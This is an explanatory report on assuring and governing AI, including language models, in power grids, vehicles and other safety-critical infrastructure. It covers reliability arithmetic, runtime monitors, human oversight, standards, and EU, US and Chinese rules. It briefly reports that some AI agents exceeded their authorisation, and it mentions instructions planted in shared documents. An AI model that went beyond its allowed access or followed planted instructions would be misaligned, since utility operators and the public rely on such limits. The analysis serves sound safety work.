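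Conventional devices such as protective relays already disconnect equipment automatically, and can detect a short circuit and cut off a line in a fraction of a second. But a relay usually acts only after something has gone wrong, so it offers less protection against a bad decision than a railway interlocking, which rejects an unsafe route before a train can enter it. If an agent raised the flow on the town's two lines to 150 MW, no relay would react, because each line would still be within its limit. The mistake would become visible only when one of the lines failed.

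## Showing that a large model is reliable enough for a safety task

A utility would need evidence that a language model almost never makes a dangerous mistake before letting it switch grid equipment without approval. Engineers have established ways of producing such evidence for relays, valves and conventional software, but testing alone can support only modest claims about a large model's reliability. The main alternative is to leave the model unproven and put simpler protection around it.

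### How engineers set safety targets

*Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on electronic systems acting correctly when something dangerous happens. The main standard for industry is IEC 61508. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, explains how it grades each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high, by one of four safety integrity levels (SILs):

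| Level | Functions needed less than once a year: failures allowed | Functions needed more often or constantly: dangerous failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

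Suppose the pressure gets too high once a year, and the owner will tolerate a burst tank once in 200 years. The shut-off function must then fail no more than once in 200 demands, which puts it in SIL 2. Many railway signalling functions meet SIL 4, though some other industries consider that level unrealistic.

Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262. As *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. If a lane-keeping system could turn the wheel too hard for the driver to resist, the protection against this must meet ASIL D.

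Numerical targets suit parts that wear out at random, such as valves. Software doesn't wear out. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that software failures are systematic, meaning that a design fault causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. The standards therefore also govern how people write and check software, with stricter rules at higher levels. For example, programmers who use one common language for industrial controllers may not write loops in safety functions. Rules like this can't be applied to the billions of learned weights in a large model.

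### Why a benchmark score is not a failure rate

A benchmark score is the share of test questions a model gets right, while a safety target limits dangerous failures per hour. To convert one into the other, an engineer must know how many decisions the model makes in an hour and what share of its errors are dangerous. Suppose a model gets 99.9% of the questions right and makes one decision a minute, and one error in 100 is dangerous. It would make a dangerous error about every 1,700 hours, or ten weeks. Even SIL 1 allows no more than one every 100,000 hours.

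The conversion also assumes that the test resembles real use. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), nobody can fully describe the mix of situations that a self-driving car will meet, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. If a model is tested mostly in fine weather, its measured failure rate will be lower than its actual rate in a country with long winters.

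A good score for the model also doesn't show that the whole system behaves safely. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that information can get lost or distorted between the sensors, the model and the machinery.

### The arithmetic of failure-free hours

Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λ*n*). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, engineers set this chance to 5%:

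e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 / *n*, or about 3/*n*

Testers who see no failures in 3,000 hours can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one per 1,000 hours. To show a rate below one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, the least demanding target for safety integrity level (SIL) 3, they need about 30 million failure-free hours, which would take a single unit running day and night some 3,400 years. The least demanding SIL 1 target would take 34 years. One failure during the SIL 3 test would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

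The same rule applies to benchmarks, with questions in place of hours. If a model got all 586 cases in the telecom fault-finding test right, its true error rate could still be 0.5%. At that rate, a model making one decision a minute would make an error about every three hours.

Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show that a driverless car is no worse, a company needs its cars to drive about 300 million miles (480 million km) without a death. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, would take about 17 months. A carmaker with 100 test cars would need decades. The company therefore needs a large fleet on the road for years to produce the evidence it should have had before putting the fleet there. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) call this the "approval trap" in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes how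 BMW assessed its first Level 3 system.

### What can shorten the testing

A fleet of 10,000 units running around the clock accumulates 30 million hours in 125 days. But the calculation requires the hours to be independent, and they aren't when the units share software, weather and a mobile network. For example, 10,000 cars driving in the same city on a sunny afternoon log 10,000 hours every hour, but none of that driving tests the model in snow.

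Aircraft makers partly solve this problem by expanding a fleet in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that an aircraft type might make 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 series had by then made over 62 million flights. At first, the regulator needs only enough confidence for six months of flights by a small fleet, because it can't get evidence for the type's whole lifetime in advance. A clean record in those months then supports the next six with a larger fleet. The argument starts from strong evidence about how engineers designed and checked the software, and large models lack such evidence.

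Such evidence can replace a lot of testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a Bayesian method that combines test results with how confident engineers were before testing. If they were 90% sure that the failure rate was negligible, about 7.5 million failure-free hours are enough to reach 95% confidence in the SIL 3 target, instead of 30 million. This reduction is justified only if they had good grounds for the 90%.

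Redundancy can help even more. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with three kinds of sensor, which brakes if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero times, once and twice. The estimated chances of a miss are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002 (the method doesn't treat a clean record as proof of perfection), so the chance that two sensors miss the same pedestrian is:

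*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, rather than 1,000. The smaller number is enough only if the sensors fail independently. If heavy spray hid one pedestrian in 10,000 from two sensors at once, the chance of failure would be ten times the estimate, and 1,000 encounters would probably not reveal it.

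Simulation lets engineers concentrate on rare events. *Closed-Loop Policies for Operational Tests of Safety-Critical Systems* (2017) points out that the rarest events often matter most in deciding whether to release a self-driving car. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 hours of driving. Engineers can simulate this 10,000 times, which is about as many encounters as a car would have in a billion hours of driving. If the car never hits the pedestrian, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the risk of 3 collisions in 10,000 encounters, or three in a billion hours. This result covers only one danger, and it depends on the estimate of how often pedestrians step out and on whether simulated images cause the same mistakes as real ones. Engineers also can't simulate a danger that nobody thought of.

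### Why updates and new conditions weaken the evidence

All these methods assume that the system stays the same. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes, however, that developers typically keep updating self-driving cars during road tests. If the assumption is applied strictly, each new version starts again at zero hours. A developer that updated its model every month would need about 41,000 units running around the clock to collect 30 million hours before the next update.

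Engineers can often reuse evidence of a conventional program's reliability after a small change, because they can trace which functions the change affects. Even so, Lundteigen writes that changing the threshold at which a safety function acts may mean revising the original risk assessment. Retraining a neural network can change weights throughout it, and nobody can trace the effects as they can in a conventional program.

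ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) warns that continued learning in use undermines the evidence that a model is reliable. Changes in operating conditions, known as drift, weaken that evidence even when the model stays the same. For example, if a city rebuilds its main junctions, a car's clean record from before the work is only a partial guide to how it will handle the new ones.

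### Surrounding the model with simpler protection

The best-known design for using an unproven controller safely is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. The capable but unproven controller does the normal work, and a simple monitor checks each action the controller proposes against fixed limits. If an action would break a limit, the monitor blocks it and switches to a fallback that engineers have verified.

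For example, if a model proposed putting 150 MW on the town's two 100 MW lines, the monitor would run the power-flow program with each line removed in turn, detect that the remaining line would be overloaded, and keep the existing settings.

A model combined with a monitor can be much safer than the model alone. Suppose the model proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous proposal in 10,000. A dangerous action then gets through once in 10 million hours. Engineers could demonstrate the first figure by testing the model for 3,000 hours without a dangerous proposal. They could demonstrate the second by analysing the monitor, which is small enough to check thoroughly.

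Developers could also update the model without repeating the whole safety argument, because the argument would rest on the monitor. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes this as the promise of the design, but warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates the conditions needed to achieve it. In the example above, a new model that made ten times as many dangerous proposals would make the system ten times as dangerous. Developers can freely replace the model only if the monitor and fallback are safe whatever the model proposes.

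The monitor also has to act while the fallback can still prevent harm. A car at 72 km/h that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, plus 2 metres if the monitor takes a tenth of a second to react. If the monitor treated the car in front as stationary, it would brake whenever the gap fell below 42 metres, which would make the car almost useless in city traffic. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, call the limited performance of monitors a major bottleneck. They propose letting the monitor use some of the learned model's output under conditions that preserve the monitor's guarantees. Designers normally forbid this because a mistake by the model could then cause an error in the monitor too.

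ISO 26262 gives carmakers some formal credit for such designs by letting them split a strict requirement between independent, diverse subsystems with lower levels, as *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) explains. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) suggests pairing an AI component that performs an ASIL D function with a monitor verified to ASIL B and a verified safe state. This seems too lenient, because the AI component would normally have to reach ASIL B as well. If nobody can verify the AI component at all, the conventional part has to meet ASIL D by itself. The CLA also runs a conventional safety system in parallel with its AI driver, which raises the same question of how much of the safety requirement the conventional system must meet.

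### Harm that no simple rule detects

Like a railway interlocking, a monitor protects only against the dangers its rules cover. If the rules did not cover one in 100 of the model's dangerous proposals, dangerous actions would get through at least once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often as before, even if the monitor caught all the others.

Limits are easy to set for speeds, distances, voltages and pressures, but not for the meaning of a document. A notice that gives a track repair crew the wrong line can still be correct in form. If a language model overlooks a conflict between two planned outages, a monitor has no proposed action to block. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds a similar gap in vehicles. Existing filters mainly check whether a manoeuvre would cause a collision or leave the drivable area, but a command can pass both checks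 and still make it impossible for the vehicle to complete its journey.

Developers can check more of a model's output if they require a fixed format. *ADMITBench* (2026) requires a language model to write its advice for an industrial plant as a structured record. A separate program then tests the record against a series of conditions and reports the first one the record fails. The program can catch a forbidden action, but a record could probably meet every condition and still recommend repairing the wrong pump. ADMITBench is a way to evaluate models, not a certified protection system.

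Agents need limits on what they can access as well as on what they propose. In 2026 several AI laboratories reported that their own agents had gone beyond what they were authorised to do, which is a reason to enforce those limits with software outside the model. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), systems built on large models increasingly have layers of safety checks, but they typically lack a defined range of conditions in which they are certified to operate and a verified fallback for use outside that range.

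Some tasks have no safe state to fall back to. An aircraft in flight can't stop the way a factory press can, and a grid has to keep supply and demand in balance. Even a stopped car can cause harm, as when San Francisco's robotaxis waited in the road for remote staff. For these tasks, the fallback has to be a second controller that can continue the work. The conventional software that already balances the grid is a good candidate, provided the utility keeps maintaining it after the model takes over.

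### People as a safety layer

At Level 2, the driver has to step in when the system fails. Werling and colleagues describe a lane-keeping system with a limiter that keeps the steering gentle enough for a driver to correct. The standard for the remaining mistakes can then be quite lax, for instance one failure to keep the lane in 1,000 hours. A carmaker can demonstrate that rate with about 3,000 hours on the road without such a failure. This assumes that the driver notices when the car drifts and corrects it.

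People are poor at catching the mistakes of automation that is usually right. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that normally alerted them to problems. They responded correctly to 59% of the events the aid missed, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Many also followed wrong advice from the aid when the gauges contradicted it.

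A person who misses 41% of problems reduces the risk by a factor of about 2.4, while even SIL 1 requires a factor of 10. Trained operators may do better than students, but the students only had to read a gauge, which is easier than finding a mistake in a long switching plan.

Drivers also need time to take over. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and a car at that speed travels about 60 to 800 metres in that time. Drivers would presumably hurry if they saw a danger, but they might also steer or brake badly, and the designer has to allow for the slowest of them.

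Requiring approval before each action avoids the takeover problem, as long as the action can wait. A company can also test its reviewers by planting known errors among the real proposals. If the reviewers catch all of about 30 planted errors, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in ten. One in ten is the highest failure rate that SIL 1 allows, and the estimate holds only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones.

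### When many operators share one model

Suppose 20 grid operators use language models, and each model gives seriously bad advice on one day in 1,000. If the models fail independently, some operator gets bad advice on about seven days a year, and its neighbours can send it power. If all 20 use the same model and the same conditions trigger the mistake, they all get bad advice on the same day, about once in three years. No operator could tell the two cases apart from its own data, because its model gives bad advice equally often in both.

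A faulty update, an outage at the cloud provider or a storm unlike any in the training data could trigger such a common-cause failure. So could an instruction an attacker planted in a document that all the operators use.

In nuclear plants with digital controls, software faults shared by identical copies are the main common-cause concern, according to *GURU*, and the established defence is a backup with a different design. Engineers often use β for the fraction of a system's failures that its backup shares. If two systems each fail once in 1,000 demands and β is 10%, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent.

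Buying the second model from another company should reduce β but may not reduce it to zero, because companies train their models on much of the same internet text and sometimes distil them from the same teacher. Researchers could estimate β by giving both models the same dangerous cases and counting those that both get wrong. A conventional program is probably a better backup because it is less likely to fail for the same reason as the first model. A human reviewer also provides some diversity, though less if they read the model's answer before forming their own view.

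### Standards for AI in safety functions

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions, according to Lundteigen. It calls for software with a correct specification, no design faults, a simple structure and predictable behaviour. A trained model's only specification is its training data, and engineers can't check its weights as they would check a program. In the 1980s, engineers raised similar objections to programmable controllers, which they feared could hide faults that wired relays did not have. The industry developed methods to address these concerns and published the first edition of the standard in 1998. It may do the same for AI, although engineers could at least read the controllers' programs.

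ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report, classifies AI systems by technology class and usage level but doesn't set requirements. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) explains that engineers can develop and review Class I systems fully with existing techniques, Class II systems only partly, and Class III systems not at all. The usage level depends on the system's role. In that paper, a model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the result, while a separate conventional system shuts the plant down. This is usage level D (unrelated to ASIL D), where the AI is outside the safety function. A large language model seems to belong in Class III, so this role suits it best for now.

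Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft scope in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* includes Class I software, and Class II software if it also meets a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, it mentions only the hardware that runs the software. The draft also recognises that a person can be part of a safety system, but doesn't cover the related human factors in detail.

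TS 22440 was unfinished in 2026. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI. The comment period on a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April. A company wanting to put a large language model inside an industrial safety function therefore had no finished general standard to certify it against, and the next edition of IEC 61508 seems unlikely to provide one.

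Since 2024, carmakers have had more specific guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts two existing standards to AI. ISO 26262 covers faults, and ISO 21448 covers sensors and software that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. Werling and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the safety target for the whole car into an acceptable error rate for the AI component. They argue that the existing standards don't explain how to do that for Level 3 automation and above. In aviation, the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint standard for learned components.

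## Official guidance and law on AI in critical infrastructure

Utilities have official advice on using AI near their equipment and, in some countries, laws to obey, but they can't yet certify a large language model for an industrial safety function. The most detailed advice isn't legally binding. The EU's AI Act is the most detailed law, but its main duties for infrastructure won't apply until December 2027.

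### What nine agencies advise

The joint guidance behind the first section's table of AI uses came out in December 2025. Its publishers are nine agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives owners of power, water, transport and similar systems four principles:

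1. *Understand AI.* Staff should know how it fails and be able to check its output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the sound of a machine.
2. *Consider whether the task needs it.* An established tool may do the job with less risk.
3. *Set up governance and testing.* The owner decides who is responsible for the system and tries it on test equipment before it goes anywhere near live equipment.
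4. *Build in oversight and failsafes.* The owner records what the system takes in and puts out, and plans for the day it fails.

The table puts predictive models at Purdue levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5. It describes established and potential uses, so an owner who puts a language model at level 3 isn't breaking a rule.

The agencies are much firmer in their list of risks, where they write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because these models hallucinate and may not be reliable enough for critical decisions. The agencies give no failure rates, but the arithmetic of failure-free hours supports the same conclusion.

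"Safety" here means physical safety, so the warning does not rule out using a model to draft shift reports or plan maintenance. But the boundary can be hard to find, because a maintenance plan that postpones a valve repair is a safety decision if the valve keeps a tank from bursting.

### Sending data out and keeping the model out

CISA and its partners prefer a push-based design for AI services that need fresh measurements, in which a computer inside the control network sends copies of the measurements out to a buffer. The model reads the buffer and has no standing access to the network. An AI service would usually log in to the control network to read measurements, but that requires a connection that accepts requests from outside, and an attacker who takes over the service can use the same connection. A utility can enforce the push-based design with a data diode, which has an optical transmitter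 on one side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can travel back.

Attackers' use of AI is another reason to close such paths. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes tests in which three of ten models produced workable plans for attacking industrial systems in roughly 90% of attempts, though nobody carried out the plans.

A one-way connection also limits the model to giving advice. If no signal can reach the breaker, the model can't open it, whatever an attacker has planted in its input. An operator who agrees with its advice has to give the command at the usual controls. However, the model can't request a measurement the utility didn't send, and the data it does receive may be several minutes old.

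The agencies advise owners to limit, but not necessarily avoid, closed-loop control where no person is in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may respond too slowly. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, such as when a value crosses a safety threshold.

Owners should also keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before they switch back. This only works if staff can still run the equipment by hand, and the agencies warn that people lose such skills when they rely on AI.

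Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The agencies therefore want owners' contracts to require the vendor to disclose every AI feature and where the model runs, warn customers if it discovers that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator turn features off. Without such terms, a routine update could add an AI feature to a substation, much as an update added a Copilot icon to LG's televisions.

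### One request, worked through

Suppose an electricity company owns 400 large transformers, and about four of them fail each year. A vendor offers a language-model agent that reads sensor data and inspection notes, warns of failures weeks ahead and switches off any transformer it classifies as dangerous. The agencies' guidance includes a fictional assessment of a similar system for a generator, and the company could follow the same steps.

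The first step would be to decide which parts of the job need a language model. A small predictive model can judge from temperatures and gas levels whether a power transformer is deteriorating. The language model is useful for finding an engineer's remark from three years ago about the same transformer.

The agencies also advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. If the system checks every transformer daily, it makes 146,000 checks a year. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 1,460 false alarms. Even if the system also caught all four failures, only one alarm in 366 would be genuine, and engineers would soon stop reading the alarms. The rate would have to fall to about 0.04% to limit false alarms to one a week.

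Applied to the rest of the offer, the guidance would probably change it like this:

| The vendor's offer | The company's version |
|---|---|
| The agent logs in to the control network | The network sends out data every ten minutes, and the agent has no account there |
| The language model predicts failures | A predictive model does, and the language model adds relevant notes and writes a summary |
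| The agent switches off suspect transformers | An engineer checks the readings, studies the effect on the grid and does the switching |
| The vendor trains its models on the company's data | The contract forbids it |
| The vendor updates the model when it likes | The company tests each update away from live equipment and can disable it |
| Nothing is planned for a loss of service | Inspections go back to a fixed schedule |

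The agencies' example omits the risk of a missed failure, which can start a fire. The only risk it mentions is that the owner might replace equipment too early. The company should set a limit for missed failures too, although it would struggle to prove that the system meets it. To be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than one failure in ten, the company would need to see it catch about 30 in a row, which would take seven and a half years at four failures a year. Using old sensor records could shorten that time.

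CISA and its partners say all actions under the guidance are voluntary and that it doesn't override existing legal duties. The company can make parts of it binding on the vendor by contract, if it is a big enough customer to insist. In North America, NERC's cybersecurity standards bind electricity companies whether or not a system contains AI. After an accident, a court might also ask why a company had ignored well-known advice.

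### When the EU AI Act treats infrastructure AI as high-risk

Most duties in the AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to a summary by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Annex III lists six infrastructure uses: critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Cars, aircraft and trains fall mainly under their own approval rules.

A system used in one of these six areas is covered only if it is also intended as a *safety component*, which is why McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* describes the provision as a "narrow gateway". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, set out two ways to meet that definition, which SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains. A system qualifies if its purpose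 is to prevent or reduce danger to health, safety or property, or if it has some other purpose but its failure would endanger them.

The second route could cover a lot of software. The vendor's agent, with permission to switch off transformers, would probably be high-risk, because a wrong command could cut power to people who depend on medical equipment at home. The company's advisory version is harder to classify. It is meant to reduce breakdowns, and if it misses a fault, protective relays should still disconnect the transformer. But a missed fault is more dangerous if the company has cancelled its regular inspections because it trusted the software.

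The preamble to the Act suggests a narrower reading. It describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it or the people around it "but which are not necessary in order for the system to function", and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. Taken literally, this would cover a model that watches a pump for danger but not one that runs the pump, even though the second is riskier. The Commission's second route avoids this odd result. The European Commission (2026) acknowledges that its guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

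### The duties, and what the delay changes

The supplier of a high-risk system must identify and reduce its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and ensure that it records logs. The supplier must also design the system so that people can oversee and stop it, and make it accurate and secure enough for its purpose. For infrastructure, the supplier judges for itself whether it has met these requirements, as the Act doesn't require an outside inspector.

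The utility that uses the system has fewer duties than the supplier. It must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, this must be reported to the authorities within two days. A utility that connects a general-purpose assistant to its switches gives the product a new, high-risk purpose, so it legally becomes the supplier and takes on the longer list of duties.

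Unlike the nine agencies' advice, these duties carry fines, which national authorities can set at up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the 2026 amendments gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

Those amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026. They moved the start of the duties for the Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery, White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives a date of 2 August 2028. The dates moved partly because companies needed technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The duties for infrastructure stayed largely the same.

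Until December 2027, a European utility can install AI in a safety role without meeting these duties, 16 months longer than the Act originally allowed. Cybersecurity law still applies. The delay may also matter after 2027, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarifies who benefits from this exemption. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030, according to datalawgy's *Commission’s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

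A pressure monitor that never changes could therefore stay exempt for decades in a private utility. A language model is less likely to stay exempt, because its developer may replace it every few months. Lawyers will have to argue over which replacements count as a significant change. A utility could also be tempted to refuse useful updates to keep the exemption.

### United States: help for operators, promises from developers

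US federal documents now often refer to "SI". In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The government presented a voluntary accord with AI companies on the same day. The vice president praised working with these companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

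The accord covers the companies that develop models. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed in early December to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to adopt minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some of the controls are supposed to stop models from getting into technical systems in unexpected ways. These could protect a utility from an AI laboratory's runaway agent, but they don't govern what the utility may connect to its own pumps.

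The government mostly offers utilities help. EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*, a wire report from late November, says CISA has added more than 200 people in critical roles and expects to add over 400 more. It also describes CISA's CI Fortify initiative, which helps operators keep essential services going during major disruptions, and Gold Eagle, a programme that looks for security flaws across infrastructure and gives more companies access to advanced models for defence.

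On 2 December, CISA, the National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement about AI discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. They saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged infrastructure companies to upgrade faster. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the statement contains no timetable or technical requirements.

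None of these measures limits how much authority a utility may give a model. Any such limit has to come from each sector's rules, which vary in strength. Electricity companies must follow NERC's standards. The Environmental Protection Agency tried in March 2023 to make states check the cybersecurity of public water systems, but withdrew the requirement that October after several states and industry groups sued.

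### China: security law first

China approaches infrastructure mainly through cybersecurity law. Regulations in force since September 2021 cover "critical information infrastructure" in telecommunications, energy, transport, water and other sectors. Operators must test their security at least once a year and report major incidents. If they buy a network product that might affect national security, the government reviews the purchase. These duties are the same whether or not a system contains a language model.

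Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, raising the maximum fines and adding an article on AI that promises closer monitoring of risks and state support for research. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public, so they don't cover a model that a grid company uses only among its own staff.

### Infrastructure that depends on AI, and AI that depends on infrastructure

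In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US research institute, argue that current safeguards are far too weak. They say infrastructure companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect them against its risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The researchers expect the stakes to be higher this time because, as AI replaces staff, fewer people will be left to step in when it fails.

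Industry groups also report that AI adoption is moving faster than governance. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, summarises five reviews of different sectors that all reached this conclusion. Their agreement is more convincing because the organisations behind them worked separately and have no regulator in common.

Pendleton and his co-authors write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid. That may be true if AI includes the forecasting models that grid operators have used for years. The claim is exaggerated for large language models, which advise some grid staff but aren't known to control any grid equipment. The warning about losing staff applies to both kinds of AI, because a company that uses an advisory tool can also decide that it needs fewer experts.

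Their other main point is that AI and infrastructure depend on each other. A grid operator may need AI to manage the grid, while the AI needs a data centre, which needs electricity, water and a telephone network. If a control room's assistant runs in a distant data centre and works 99.9% of the time, it is unavailable for about nine hours a year. Those hours would hardly matter if they were spread over ordinary days, but a large blackout may also cut the data link, and the operators would lose the assistant just as hundreds of alarms came in. The data centre's backup generators wouldn't help if the control room couldn't reach it.

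An availability figure doesn't show what a fallback depends on, so a utility has to trace those dependencies. A second AI service in another city may need the same network as the first, whereas a printed procedure works without electricity. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* recommends mapping and stress-testing the systems that AI relies on, so that the failure of one component doesn't spread. The US advocacy group ARI (2026) argues for treating AI infrastructure as its own critical sector, partly because existing rules don't manage risks that affect the whole sector.

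Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI systems can cope with uncertainty that resembles their training data, but struggle in crises where one failure sets off others. They propose choosing among four modes of human oversight based on the task's complexity, its risk and how severe the consequences of a mistake would be.

*Load-Bearing* is addressed to federal and state governments as well as companies. It calls for action soon, because a utility that has rebuilt its operations around AI will find it expensive to go back.

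### The cost of waiting

Equipment can also fail while a company delays adopting AI. US Energy Department officials say AI is helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). Deloitte's *AI for infrastructure resilience* credits predictive maintenance and early-warning systems with lower costs and faster recovery, although Deloitte, a consulting firm, has an interest in such projects. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a group of large operators, says of upgrades in general, in Business News This Week's *Alliance for Critical Infrastructure Adds Six Sector CEOs*: "Every change carries some risk. So does inaction." It too recommends testing changes carefully and introducing them in stages.

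The company with 400 transformers has four failures a year. If the software caught half of them, each year of delay would mean two breakdowns the company could have prevented, and perhaps a fire. That is a good reason not to spend years debating the advisory version.

The agent's warnings are a much weaker reason to let it do the switching. They come weeks ahead, so an engineer has time to read them, and automatic switching would save only minutes. Protective relays already handle faults that need a response within a fraction of a second. Most of the benefits that supporters of faster adoption describe, such as better maintenance and earlier warnings, also come from systems that advise people, and a utility can get those benefits while following the nine agencies' guidance almost exactly.
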